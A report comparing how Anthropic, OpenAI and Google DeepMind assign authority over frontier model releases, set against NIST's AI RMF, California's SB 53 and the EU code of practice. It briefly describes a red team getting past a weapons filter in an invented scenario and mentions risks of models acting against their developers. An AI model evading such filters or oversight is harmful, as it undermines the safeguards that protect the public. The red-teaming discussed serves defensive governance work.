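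If a risk of severe harm develops quickly, perhaps because staff have discovered something new about a model, OpenAI can ask the SAG to process a report urgently under a fast-track procedure. Meanwhile, the SAG's chair should coordinate with Leadership on an immediate response. Leadership still makes the decision when the fast track is used.

In November 2026, OpenAI described its reviews differently, writing that the determinations from its safety reviews between stages "may be reviewed" with the SAG, and that the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) oversees them.

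That wording is looser than the 2025 framework, under which the SAG reviews the reports for each deployment in scope. The two are compatible if "may" covers only lesser steps, such as moving a minor model into internal use. If it also covers the release of a frontier model, the SAG's review has become optional. While the 2025 framework is in force, its firmer commitment should apply to the deployments it covers.

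The framework gives less guidance on whether to continue training. If OpenAI's forecasts suggest that a model could pose a severe risk during development, the company picks a version of the unfinished model to go through the process. According to OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, developers should now have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI is working on a framework to codify this, and will need to decide who reads the documentation and who can stop the run.

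OpenAI (2026) introduced a second framework in May, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices fit new legal requirements. It is OpenAI's official framework under California's law on frontier AI and its public summary under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation for managing the most serious risks. A regulator in California would therefore start from the newer document, although the SAG's options and Leadership's final say are set out in the Preparedness Framework.

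### Google DeepMind's risk process and the Launch Review forum

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets out a five-step process that includes identifying the ways a model could cause severe harm. The company currently tracks four areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and the combined risks of automated AI research and of models that act against their developers' intentions.

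Staff next assess inherent risk, which is the risk without safeguards. They run early warning evaluations to see how close the model is to a Critical Capability Level. Since April 2026 they have also tested for some lower thresholds, called Tracked Capability Levels, meant for significant but not severe harm. The company then applies safeguards against theft and misuse of the model and assesses the residual risk. For a model at a critical level, this last assessment draws on a safety case, a structured and evidence-based argument about risk.

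The last step is a risk acceptance determination. If a model reaches none of the levels, Google DeepMind treats its risk as acceptable. If the model reaches a level for misuse, the company must judge whether the safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. It considers how well the safeguards work, how widely it plans to release the model, how often related harm has occurred, and what similar models are already available. If rivals offer equally capable models with few safeguards, it reasons that releasing its own probably adds little risk.

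This judgement about misuse applies only to external releases, so employees can use the model and researchers can continue to develop it before anyone has made that judgement. The model's security must be adequate at those earlier stages too, but the company can accept less than the recommended level if, for example, this matches the protection others give to similar models.

Google DeepMind describes these steps almost entirely as things "we" assess. One footnote mentions "the appropriate governance function", which can allow a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers, without a full capability assessment. The company does not identify this function, which can accept the risk even when the model has reached a critical level.

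The April version also added a section on governance, in which Google says it has allocated responsibilities across the organisation and has procedures for escalating problems. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of GovAI's staff, calls the section thin and objects that it does not say who is responsible for which decisions.

Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum reviews the company's models and "approves model releases", according to Google's *Progress Report* (2026), its February account of its work on responsible AI. Products that use those models go through separate reviews.

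Laurie Richardson, Google's vice president for trust and safety, signed the report's foreword, but Google does not name a chair or any members in the passage on the forum. Nor does it say there whether the members vote, or whether Google DeepMind's chief executive has to agree with them. Google also does not explain how the forum fits into the five steps, which it published two months later. The forum might make the risk acceptance determination itself, or another group might make it and pass it on.

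Senior executives and some of Alphabet's directors sit on another body, the AGI Futures Council. It advises the board and management on the long-term opportunities and risks of artificial general intelligence, but does not approve models.

Google publishes reasons for some of its decisions. When it launched Gemini 3, it released a report on how it had tested the model against the critical levels and why it had "deemed it safe to deploy". The *Progress Report* says that a forum approved the release but doesn't name the forum's members.

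### One model at three companies

In this invented example, each company has trained the same model, which is about to cross a threshold for biological weapons. In automated tests, the model scores above the company's warning mark, and the results suggest that someone with a biology degree could use it to make a known pathogen. Two outside specialists are unconvinced because the tests involved no laboratory work. The model's filter stops nearly every dangerous request, but a red team found a way around it after two weeks, and the monitoring system caught only some of the team's attempts. The sales staff want to launch in ten days.

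| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses the model? | In-house experts | Staff, who report to the SAG | Staff, with outside experts as needed |
| Who advises? | Staff who comment on the assessment, and usually outside experts | The SAG | Not public |
| Who approves the release? | The RSO, jointly with the CEO if it is part of the plans approved with a Risk Report | The CEO or a designee | The Launch Review forum |
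| Who accepts the residual risk? | The CEO and the RSO, by approving the Risk Report | The CEO or a designee | Not public |
| Which executive may overrule? | None stated | The CEO or a designee may overrule the SAG | Not public |
| Whose name is on the decision? | The RSO's, and Amodei's if he approves it too | Altman's, unless he designates someone | Nobody's |

The test results fit Anthropic's threshold for weapons that already exist. A model crosses it if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain such weapons and use them, with serious potential for catastrophic damage. For this threshold, Anthropic plans to maintain protections at least as strong as those it already has, including filters, access controls, red-teaming and payments to outsiders who find flaws. Crossing the threshold would not in itself stop the release, since the company might have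 put these protections in place for an earlier model.

Anthropic's experts would have to judge whether the protections still work and whether the model is significantly more capable than earlier ones. If it is, the company must publish an analysis when it launches the model. The RSO could approve the launch, or refuse until the engineers have fixed the filter. The policy sets no minimum score for the filter. Anthropic expects to be able to make a strong argument that its models will not make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, but it does not guarantee this.

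If the launch were part of the plans in a Risk Report, Amodei and the RSO would decide together, and the comments they received could include the red team's findings. The policy gives neither of them the power to overrule the other. An impatient chief executive could argue that the policy did not cover this decision, but interpreting the policy is the RSO's job.

OpenAI's threshold is similar. A model reaches the High level in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, beyond what tools available in 2021 could give. Because the model has scored above the preset mark, the SAG could not conclude from the tests alone that it was below the threshold. The specialists' doubts would be a good reason to ask for a deep dive, perhaps a study in which novices try some of the steps in a laboratory. That would almost certainly take longer than ten days.

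If the SAG determined that the model was at High, the staff would have to use the Safeguards Report to address the red team's method and the monitoring failures. The SAG would then probably ask for more tests or recommend a narrower release, for example to research institutions that OpenAI had vetted. If its members disagreed, the chair would decide for the group.

Altman or his designee could still approve the launch on schedule. But a model at High needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, so he would have to conclude that the safeguards were sufficient and the SAG was wrong, not just that the launch was worth the danger. OpenAI says it will document the SAG's decision and reasoning internally and publish its own reasoning for a major deployment, but it does not promise to tell the public that the SAG disagreed.

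At Google DeepMind, staff would assess how close the model was to a critical level and draw up a response plan. Deciding which level applied might be hard. According to the GovAI reviewer, the tracked and critical levels for weapons both cover people with low to medium resources and differ only in whether the harm would be "significant" or "severe", a distinction the reviewer finds unclear. The choice of level matters here because the residual risk assessment needs a safety case only if the model is at the critical level.

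The company would then consider the mixed evidence on safeguards. If rivals already offered similar models with weaker filters, that could help it conclude that the remaining risk was acceptable. The Launch Review forum would then approve or refuse the release. People at Google would have decided which level applied, whether the risk was acceptable and whether to launch, but outsiders could not tell whether the same people made all three decisions or who could overrule them.

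Anthropic's board and the LTBT would have to approve the Risk Report if a comparison with rivals played a major role in the decision. OpenAI's SAG routinely considers rival models, but if the company adjusted its safeguard requirements because of them, it would have to acknowledge this publicly.

The companies would differ more if the test results were worse. If the tests suggested that the model could help an expert develop a new pathogen as dangerous as the worst known ones, OpenAI would classify the model as Critical. Under its 2025 framework, it would then have to halt further development until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

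Anthropic's threshold for new weapons is a model that a well-funded team could use in place of one of a few hundred leading specialists. At that point, Anthropic plans to extend protections at least as strong as its current ones to more kinds of use, identify the most worrying routes to an attack and share them with policymakers. It also thinks developers should be able to withstand well-resourced attackers, but it recommends this for the whole industry and does not commit to doing it alone. Amodei and the RSO would have to use their judgement at this threshold, whereas OpenAI's leaders have an instruction to stop, at least on paper.

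### How the three paths compare with GOVERN 2.3 and MANAGE 1.1

All three companies have a step for deciding whether to proceed with a model, as MANAGE 1.1 describes. MANAGE 1.1 also covers whether the model achieves its purposes, but the companies' frameworks focus on risk and contain little about this. Anthropic comes closest to covering both, because it must explain in each Risk Report whether the benefits justify the risks.

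OpenAI fits the outcome most closely for releases, since its framework calls for a decision on each deployment it covers. It fits less well for training, where the framework gives a clear instruction only for models at Critical. Anthropic's determination covers both development and deployment plans, but the company makes it periodically, and its link to a single release depends on how the RSO interprets the duty to approve "relevant" decisions. Google DeepMind's risk acceptance determination also covers both, but the company can continue developing a model at a misuse threshold without deciding whether its safeguards against misuse work.

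Google DeepMind can meet MANAGE 1.1 without naming anyone. GOVERN 2.3 is harder to confirm because it depends on what a company's executives take responsibility for.

Anthropic satisfies this outcome for Risk Reports because its chief executive must approve them. One objection is that two approvers blur accountability. The chief executive may trust the RSO on the science, while the RSO assumes the chief executive has weighed everything else. After a disaster, each could blame the other for missing the problem. The policy does not specify what happens if they disagree or require them to record separate reasons.

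Even so, two approvers are better than one if both must agree, because either can then block a dangerous model. Both are answerable because the policy identifies their roles, and NIST's wording does not require a single person. The objection is stronger for a release between Risk Reports, because the RSO is the only clearly identified approver and the policy describes the RSO as a "designated member of staff", who need not be an executive. If the RSO approved such a release alone and Anthropic did not treat the chief executive as answerable for it, the company would fall short of GOVERN 2.3. The policy could remove this doubt by requiring both of them to approve every release that needs an off-cycle analysis.

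OpenAI has the simplest arrangement, with one person making the decision and accepting the residual risk. Its weak point is that the framework makes "the CEO or a person designated by them" responsible, but does not specify that the designee must be an executive or that the chief executive still answers for the result. It also does not commit OpenAI to announcing that Altman has designated someone, so an outsider could wrongly assume that he released a particular model.

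Delegation is normal in a large company, and NIST's suggestions include documenting it. A chief executive who delegates these decisions also remains answerable, in the ordinary sense, for his choice of deputy. OpenAI would comfortably meet GOVERN 2.3 if it required the designee to be a senior executive and recorded the name with each decision. Under its current framework, OpenAI meets the outcome whenever the chief executive decides, but otherwise it depends on who the designee is.

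Google DeepMind may also achieve GOVERN 2.3. Executives may sit on the Launch Review forum, and internal documents may state which of them answers for its approvals. NIST does not require a company to publish either fact. But Google has published only the forum's name and a general statement that it has allocated responsibilities, which is too little for an outsider to conclude that its executives have taken responsibility for a release. A forum may make better decisions than one person because its members can catch each other's mistakes, but Google could still identify an executive who answers for the releases it approves.

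## What is written down about each role's authority

An executive can approve risky models for years without any written statement that she has the authority to do so. Her colleagues may know what she can decide, but a new employee or a regulator would not, and other executives might dispute her successor's powers. Written authority is also easier to enforce, because staff can point to it when someone ignores it.

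NIST's GOVERN 2.1 covers written roles but does not clearly cover powers, so a useful test should check whether each company names the role, lists its powers, records its decisions, and specifies who can interpret or change the document that defines it. Control over changes matters because a rule does little to limit people who can rewrite it at will.

| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
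|---|---|---|---|
| Does the framework name the role? | Yes, the RSO and the CEO | Yes, the SAG and OpenAI Leadership | No, only "the appropriate governance function" |
| Does it list the role's powers? | Six duties for the RSO, including approval of relevant decisions | The SAG's options and Leadership's final say | Not by role |
| Does the company record decisions? | Yes, for Risk Reports, which go to the board and the LTBT | Yes, internally, with the SAG's reasoning | It publishes reasons for some releases |
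| Who interprets the document? | The RSO | The SAG, on which models it covers | Not public |
| Who changes it? | The CEO and RSO propose, and the board approves in consultation with the LTBT | The SAG recommends and Leadership decides | Not public |

### Powers and records

Anthropic publishes the longest list of duties, but only some are clearly powers. The RSO can approve or refuse relevant decisions. The RSO also oversees "the allocation of sufficient resources", a vaguer duty. The RSO can presumably ask for more security engineers, for example, but the policy does not oblige anyone to fund them. The policy also does not expressly let the RSO stop a training run that has already begun, although refusing to approve a development decision might have that effect. The published list is not exhaustive, so the RSO may have wider powers under internal documents.

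Anthropic's record-keeping is stronger. Its current policy requires that at least 200 employees receive each Risk Report without redactions, and that all staff with regular clearance receive a version with very few. The company must disclose each redaction in the public version. It must also document reports that it has broken the policy and update the board on them every quarter. About once a year, it must commission an outside review of whether it followed its main procedures, but the review does not cover whether its decisions were good.

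The policy does not require the RSO to record how they interpret it. For example, if the RSO decides that a new model is not "significantly more capable" than earlier ones, Anthropic does not have to publish an off-cycle analysis of it, and outsiders would not learn that anyone had considered the question. Anthropic could easily fix this by keeping a log of such judgements and giving it to the outside reviewer.

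OpenAI describes the SAG's options and Leadership's final say more clearly than Anthropic describes the RSO's powers. OpenAI's framework also lets employees ask for a summary of a model's test results and the SAG's recommendation, with limits for very sensitive information. Employees have to know a review has happened before they can ask about it, whereas Anthropic distributes its Risk Reports without being asked.

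### Who can interpret and change the rules

At Anthropic, the RSO's power to interpret the policy can determine who else takes part in a decision. The board and the LTBT must approve a Risk Report if marginal risk analysis, the comparison with rivals' models, plays "a major role" in the decision to go ahead. By reading that phrase narrowly, the RSO could leave the decision with the two executives. The board and the LTBT would still receive the report promptly after its approval, but the company might already have acted on it.

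Anthropic has worded its test for redacted Risk Reports better. A report counts as significantly redacted if any one of the RSO, the chief executive, the board or the LTBT judges that it is, even if the others disagree. If a significantly redacted report covers a model past the threshold for automated research, Anthropic must obtain a full external review. It could use the same approach for marginal risk, so that the board or the trust could decide for itself that a case needed its approval.

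The chief executive and the RSO propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them. The board must consult the LTBT but does not need its consent. Anthropic must publish the new version, with a record of what changed, on or before the day it takes effect. The policy sets no notice period, so the company could amend it on the day of a launch.

The board approves changes to the RSP, but Anthropic now keeps many of its concrete goals in the Frontier Safety Roadmap, and the policy does not specify who approves changes to the Roadmap. Anthropic describes these as public goals rather than hard commitments, and says it will try not to weaken a goal simply because it cannot achieve it. It must discuss changes and missed goals in its Risk Reports.

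Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* archives goals that the company has completed or meaningfully changed. One goal was to find ways around its own filters for biological and chemical weapons at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme combined. Anthropic set a target date of 1 January 2027, recorded the goal as complete on 6 October 2026 and removed it from the Roadmap on 19 October. This is a good result if accurate, but Anthropic assessed it itself.

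At OpenAI, the SAG reviews proposed amendments and makes a recommendation, which Leadership can accept or reject. The chief executive can therefore change the rules that limit his own decisions. The board's safety committee can step in afterwards, but an amendment does not need its approval first. Anthropic's rule is better on this point because its chief executive needs the board's agreement to change its rules.

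### How Anthropic's policy has changed

| Version | Effective date | Main changes to decisions and checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Committed Anthropic to appointing an RSO |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Expanded the RSO's duties and replaced tests specified in advance with a broader case for safety |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Added a weapons threshold and split the one for AI research in two |
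| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Narrowed the range of attackers that its security had to stop |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Replaced the commitment to pause and introduced Risk Reports and the Roadmap |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clarified the freedom to pause and revised the use of staff comments |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Let the LTBT request external reviews and approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Rewrote the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons |
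| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Rewrote the threshold for automated research and limited who receives unredacted reports |

Version 2.0 reduced the board's role in testing. Anthropic explained that its most accurate tests changed too often for advance board approval to be practical.

The February 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy mattered most. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described itself as a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk below acceptable levels. Anthropic could always amend the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. But while that version was in force, executives had a written instruction to wait if they lacked adequate safeguards.

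Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) removed that general instruction. The company argued that the risk to society depends on what every developer does. It said that if a careful developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

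The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit" to following the recommendations unilaterally. One recommendation is that, when AI can dramatically accelerate research, developers restrict the ability of insiders, including the chief executive, to get around company rules on using the models. At that point, Anthropic itself plans to log critical development work and use AI to look for worrying behaviour by insiders. That could detect an executive's misuse of a model but would not necessarily prevent it.

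An appendix commits Anthropic to delaying development and deployment as needed in two situations:

- Anthropic has built, or will soon build, a model past the automated research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It must then have a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument of this kind. It must then match or exceed their overall efforts to reduce risk.

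Neither commitment applies in the situation that seems most likely, where several companies are close together and some are careless. Anthropic says it would still strongly consider pausing in other cases. The rewrite gave the chief executive and the RSO more discretion, because they now have to judge whether a risk is justified where the earlier policy required them to wait.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy required "separate internal reviewers" to comment on each Risk Report. Version 3.4 commits Anthropic to seeking comprehensive internal feedback but drops the word "separate". The drafters' own team could now provide the comments without breaking the policy, though Anthropic may still use separate reviewers in practice. Anthropic described the version 3.1 revisions, which included a change to how it uses this feedback, as mostly clarifications.

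Anthropic has revised the threshold for automated research twice since February. Version 3.0 set it at a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. Version 3.1 clarified that this meant progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. Under version 3.4, the threshold is not crossed if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. Anthropic said the threshold had proved difficult to put into practice.

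Four months later Anthropic decided that it had met the threshold, based on the models it expects to build and its overall rate of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company disclosed this on 10 November in an amendment to its share sale documents. The day before, it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain about this.

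Both statements can be true, but they expose a gap in the policy. The requirement for a full external review applies when a significantly redacted Risk Report covers a model that Anthropic concludes has crossed the threshold. If the company as a whole has crossed the threshold but no single model has, the requirement may not yet apply. Anthropic says it is evaluating the implications. Under its policy, the RSO would make that judgement, and a narrow reading could delay the review.

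### Google's councils and OpenAI's rewrite

Google's framework used to identify more of the groups involved. The February 2025 version gave three examples of bodies that might review and approve the response plan for a model that reached an alert threshold: Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust & Safety Compliance Council. The AGI Safety Council was also to review periodically how the company carried out the framework.

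The earlier text was loose because it let Google choose which of the bodies to use, but an outsider could at least ask the AGI Safety Council whether it had approved a particular plan. In version 3.1, Google describes its governance at greater length but no longer names these bodies.

The two Google DeepMind councils still exist, so their absence from the framework does not show that they have lost their powers. Google may have left them out to avoid revising the document whenever it reorganised. If so, it could keep the general wording and publish a separate list of the bodies and their powers, updated as needed.

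OpenAI has been announcing new practices, such as safety documentation for training runs, in separate articles while it rewrites its main document, the Preparedness Framework. It has not said whether the framework's amendment procedure covers these changes.

Staff therefore must reconcile several texts. OpenAI still calls the Preparedness Framework its foundation, which suggests that it should prevail if the texts conflict. In the rewrite, OpenAI could state which text prevails and require board approval for future amendments. Under the current rule, Leadership will decide whether to include either change.

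### California's law and the separate compliance frameworks

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risk. This requirement applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than a set amount of computing power. They must describe how they approach ten subjects, two of which are directly relevant to the comparison with NIST.

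The law requires the developer to describe its "internal governance practices" for ensuring that it carries out the processes in its framework. It does not require a safety officer, a committee or a named approver. The developer must also describe how it reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company. This goes further than GOVERN 2.1 because it ties governance to a particular decision, but the company still chooses who makes that decision.

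The other subject is how the developer incorporates national and international standards and industry best practices. The AI RMF is an obvious document to cite, though the law does not require anyone to follow it. A company could explain which parts it uses and which it does not.

SB 53 is stricter about changes. Developers must review the framework at least once a year and, if they make a material change, publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation, including a company's failure to follow its own framework.

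Anthropic handles the requirements of SB 53 and similar laws in compliance frameworks separate from its RSP. OpenAI similarly uses a separate document, its Frontier Governance Framework. Anthropic explains that the RSP uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, while laws define the term with specific thresholds. California's threshold is a single incident that contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage.

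Keeping the documents separate lets a company write its voluntary policy in ordinary language and change it as its research develops, without fitting every sentence to a statute. But it also means that Anthropic can probably break a promise in the RSP without violating SB 53's rule on following its framework, provided the compliance document does not contain the same promise. Anthropic may still be liable if it misleads the public about how it manages catastrophic risk.

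The law also gives companies a reason to keep their legal documents general, because they risk a penalty for each detailed promise in them that they break. Regulators could therefore receive the less demanding of a company's two documents.

### The European code

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which has a chapter on safety and security for developers of the most capable models. Signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the EU AI Act.

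The code divides responsibility for severe risks, which it calls systemic risks, into four parts. It then describes one way to allocate them, and a company that adopts this allocation is presumed to have met this part of the code.

| Responsibility | Who holds it under the code's model allocation | Nearest NIST passage |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight of risk management | A specific board committee, or a suitable independent body | Playbook: organisations "can establish board committees" |
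| Ownership of the risks | Executives who run the work that creates them, such as research or product development | GOVERN 2.3: executive leadership takes responsibility |
| Support and monitoring | At least one executive who does not run that work | Playbook: some organisations have a designated officer |
| Assurance that the process is adequate | A designated party, such as the head of internal audit, who reports to the board or an independent body | MEASURE 1.3: people who did not build the system take part in assessing it |

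The code is more exact than NIST in three places. It specifies the organisational level at which each responsibility belongs, so a company could not hand all of them to a junior risk team. It makes the executives who create the risk its owners, whereas a general statement from the leadership would satisfy GOVERN 2.3. It also excludes those executives from monitoring. NIST recommends separate management too, but only as a suggested action in the Playbook.

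If the same vice president ran model research and signed off the risk assessments, the company could still achieve NIST's outcomes, provided its executives took responsibility and some of its assessors had not built the model. It would not match the code's model allocation, because the vice president would be monitoring risks from her own work.

A company can depart from the code's allocation of responsibilities and still meet the general commitment to define them clearly, if its arrangements suit its structure. The code does not give the monitoring executive a veto over a release. It also does not require a company to publish who holds each responsibility, so Google could have allocated all four properly without saying so in its framework.

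When a company changes its framework, it must include a changelog explaining how and why, and the EU's AI Office should receive the new version within five business days. Like California's rule, this creates a record after the company has decided. Neither rule requires the company to consult anyone outside before it weakens a safeguard.

### Are the documents too easy to change?

Critics have objected that the documents say too little and that companies can revise them too easily. The GovAI reviewer called Google's governance section thin. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, argues that Anthropic's policy relies on flexibility and "strong arguments", and that outsiders mainly have to trust the company because it can change the contents at any time. He still expects the policy to influence what Anthropic does.

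Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, criticised Anthropic this autumn for abandoning its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. He also called its compliance framework a weaker alternative to the RSP, with no binding provisions on internal deployment. Even if he is right about its contents, the framework might still satisfy SB 53, which requires a developer to describe how it manages the risks of internal use but does not set a particular limit.

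According to thezvi's summary in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei's long reply to Calvin defended both the rewritten policy and the compliance framework as necessary for flexibility. Amodei also listed costly decisions that Anthropic had made for safety, such as delaying the general release of its Mythos models for several months until it had stronger protections against cyberattacks. Those decisions are evidence of how the current leaders behave, but weaker evidence of what the documents would require of different leaders.

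GovAI thinks it is better for Anthropic to be honest about its constraints, but worries that other developers will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

Anthropic's history partly supports the case for flexibility. In 2024, Anthropic reported that its staff had replaced some of the tests named in its first policy with ones they considered better, although the policy could be read as requiring an amendment first. A company should be able to replace a bad test quickly. The repeated revisions to the automated research threshold also look like attempts to define something that is hard to measure.

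Other changes were more convenient for the company. In the same 2024 report, Anthropic admitted finishing a round of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months, saying that rushed tests were less informative. In May 2025, it decided that its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under that standard. Anthropic reasoned that few employees could steal a model and that the main danger was large numbers of people getting around its filters. Both explanations are plausible, but an outsider cannot easily tell whether the company would have reached the same conclusions without a missed deadline or an approaching launch.

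Policies need revising, but a company still has to decide who can revise them and how quickly. Anthropic could require 30 days' public notice before any change that weakens a safeguard, with board approval required for emergency exceptions. The company could then no longer loosen a requirement in the week before a launch that depended on it, but staff could still replace an outdated test at once if the new one was at least as demanding.

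## Whether those who oversee are separate from those who develop

Anthropic involves a safety officer, and OpenAI an advisory group, when the chief executive decides on a dangerous model. Their involvement helps less if the officer or the group's members also lead model development, because they would then be judging their own work.

Separation can exist at three levels:

- Separate people: whoever checks the model did not help to build it.
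- Separate reporting lines: the checker and the builder answer to different managers, at least below the chief executive.
- Separate interests: the checker does not gain from the launch through pay, shares, promotion or reputation.

Suppose a security engineer tests a new model's ability to write malware. She did not build the model, so different people develop and test it. But if her manager also runs the training team, he can cut her testing time to keep the launch on schedule, and her next promotion depends on him. Moving her to a risk department would give her a separate reporting line, but she would still share the developers' financial interest in the launch if she owned stock that would rise in value if it succeeded.

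Staff who own shares in their employer rarely have interests separate from the company's. Anthropic has filed for a public share sale, and ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) reports that OpenAI's could come in 2027. A developer can reasonably separate its overseers from its developers in staffing and reporting lines, but for overseers with separate interests it needs trustees, independent directors or outside assessors.

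### The three lines model

Banks and many other large companies organise this kind of separation with the three lines model. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) published the current version in 2020. First-line staff make the product or deliver the service and manage the risks that come with it. Second-line staff use their expertise in risk to support, monitor and challenge the first line. A bank's compliance department is a typical example. Internal auditors form the third line. They check whether the other two are doing their jobs and report to the board.

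The IIA lets an organisation combine the first two lines, because both belong to management, but it requires internal audit to be independent of management. The auditors answer to the board and need free access to the people and records they examine.

The EU code's model allocation follows a similar pattern, with its assurance role as the third line.

Jonas Schuett, a researcher at GovAI, applied the model to AI companies in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023). He argued that it could help them find risks that no team covers, make their risk management more effective, and let the board oversee management better.

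Schuett argued for the third line in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2024). He wrote that dangerous abilities can appear in a model unpredictably and go unnoticed, and that it is hard to assess the risks or to stop a model causing harm after its release. Internal auditors could find practices that do not work, give the board a more accurate picture of the risk, and take reports from whistleblowers.

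He also acknowledged that internal audit adds friction, that senior management can capture it, and that its value depends on whether the auditors can recognise bad practices.

The last of these limits is serious at an AI company. An auditor with little technical training could check whether staff ran the biology tests they promised, whether anyone changed the warning threshold after seeing the results, and whether the summary for the chief executive left out an awkward finding. But she would struggle to tell whether the tests measured the danger.

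Schuett's case also rests mainly on practice in other industries, where the model has a mixed record. Large banks had all three lines before the 2008 financial crisis and still took ruinous risks. But the weaknesses of internal audit are a poor reason for a developer to have no equivalent.

### Who holds the posts

Anthropic announced in October 2024 that Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, would become Responsible Scaling Officer. He succeeded Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, who continued as chief technology officer. Both men were senior technical leaders while they held the post.

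Anthropic can replace the RSO without amending its policy, which describes the RSO only as a designated member of staff. If Kaplan still has the job, he presumably reports to Dario Amodei as one of his executives. The six duties that Anthropic lists for the RSO do not include reporting separately to the board, although the board receives every Risk Report that the two men approve.

At OpenAI, the chief executive or his designee appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) and its chair. Members serve for one year. OpenAI says Leadership may reappoint members for continuity while keeping "fresh and timely perspectives" in the group. It expects the role of chair to rotate.

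OpenAI's framework does not name the SAG's chair. In 2025 a company spokesperson told the newsletter Obsolete that a restructuring had consolidated "all governance" of safety under the SAG, with Sandhini Agarwal, who had been at OpenAI for five years, as chair (*Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*). Agarwal left the company in July 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). It is unclear whether she was still chair then, or who chairs the SAG now.

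Google DeepMind has named the leaders of its two councils. Dragan, Shah and colleagues (April 2025) wrote in *Taking a responsible path to AGI* that Shane Legg led the AGI Safety Council, which analyses risks and recommends safety measures. Legg is a co-founder of the company and its chief AGI scientist.

Chief operating officer Lila Ibrahim and Helen King, the senior director of responsibility, co-chaired the Responsibility and Safety Council. The council reviews research, projects and collaborations against Google's AI Principles, and it also advises and works with research and product teams. Neither co-chair had a research title, so among the named roles this is the clearest case of leadership from outside model development.

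### OpenAI's reorganisations in 2026

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), a dedicated preparedness team did the technical work. It ran evaluations, did research, forecast risks and reported regularly to the SAG. In December 2025 the company advertised for a new head of preparedness to lead the framework's technical strategy and execution, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025). Dylan Scandinaro joined from Anthropic in February to lead the team.

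In July 2026 Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff in a memo that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, whose title changed from vice president of research and head of alignment to vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems, reporting to Glaese, in place of Johannes Heidecke, who was leaving. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) relays these details from Wired, which saw the memo, and includes an on-the-record statement from Chen.

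The merger was the second time in under two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research lead, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026). Heidecke's work had covered model alignment and reward systems, which shape how a model behaves, as well as the tests for dangerous abilities. So even before the merger, one manager was responsible both for making models safer and for finding out how dangerous they were.

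In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the preparedness team at the end of July. Senior staff in existing teams had taken over its subjects, with biological risk and cybersecurity assigned separately. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI preparedness team* that OpenAI described the change as streamlining, and points out that no single team now had the whole picture.

OpenAI denied on 18 August disbanding the team. A spokesperson told Constantin that the company's research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report. According to Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*, Scandinaro was staying at OpenAI to focus on AI self-improvement.

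The two accounts differ on whether the group still counts as a team, but they agree that a senior person is responsible for each subject. If Jain reads all the results, she has the overall picture that Constantin found missing, and the SAG should have it too. Two specialists could still miss the risk from a model that is moderately good at both biology and hacking if neither finds the results in their own subject alarming.

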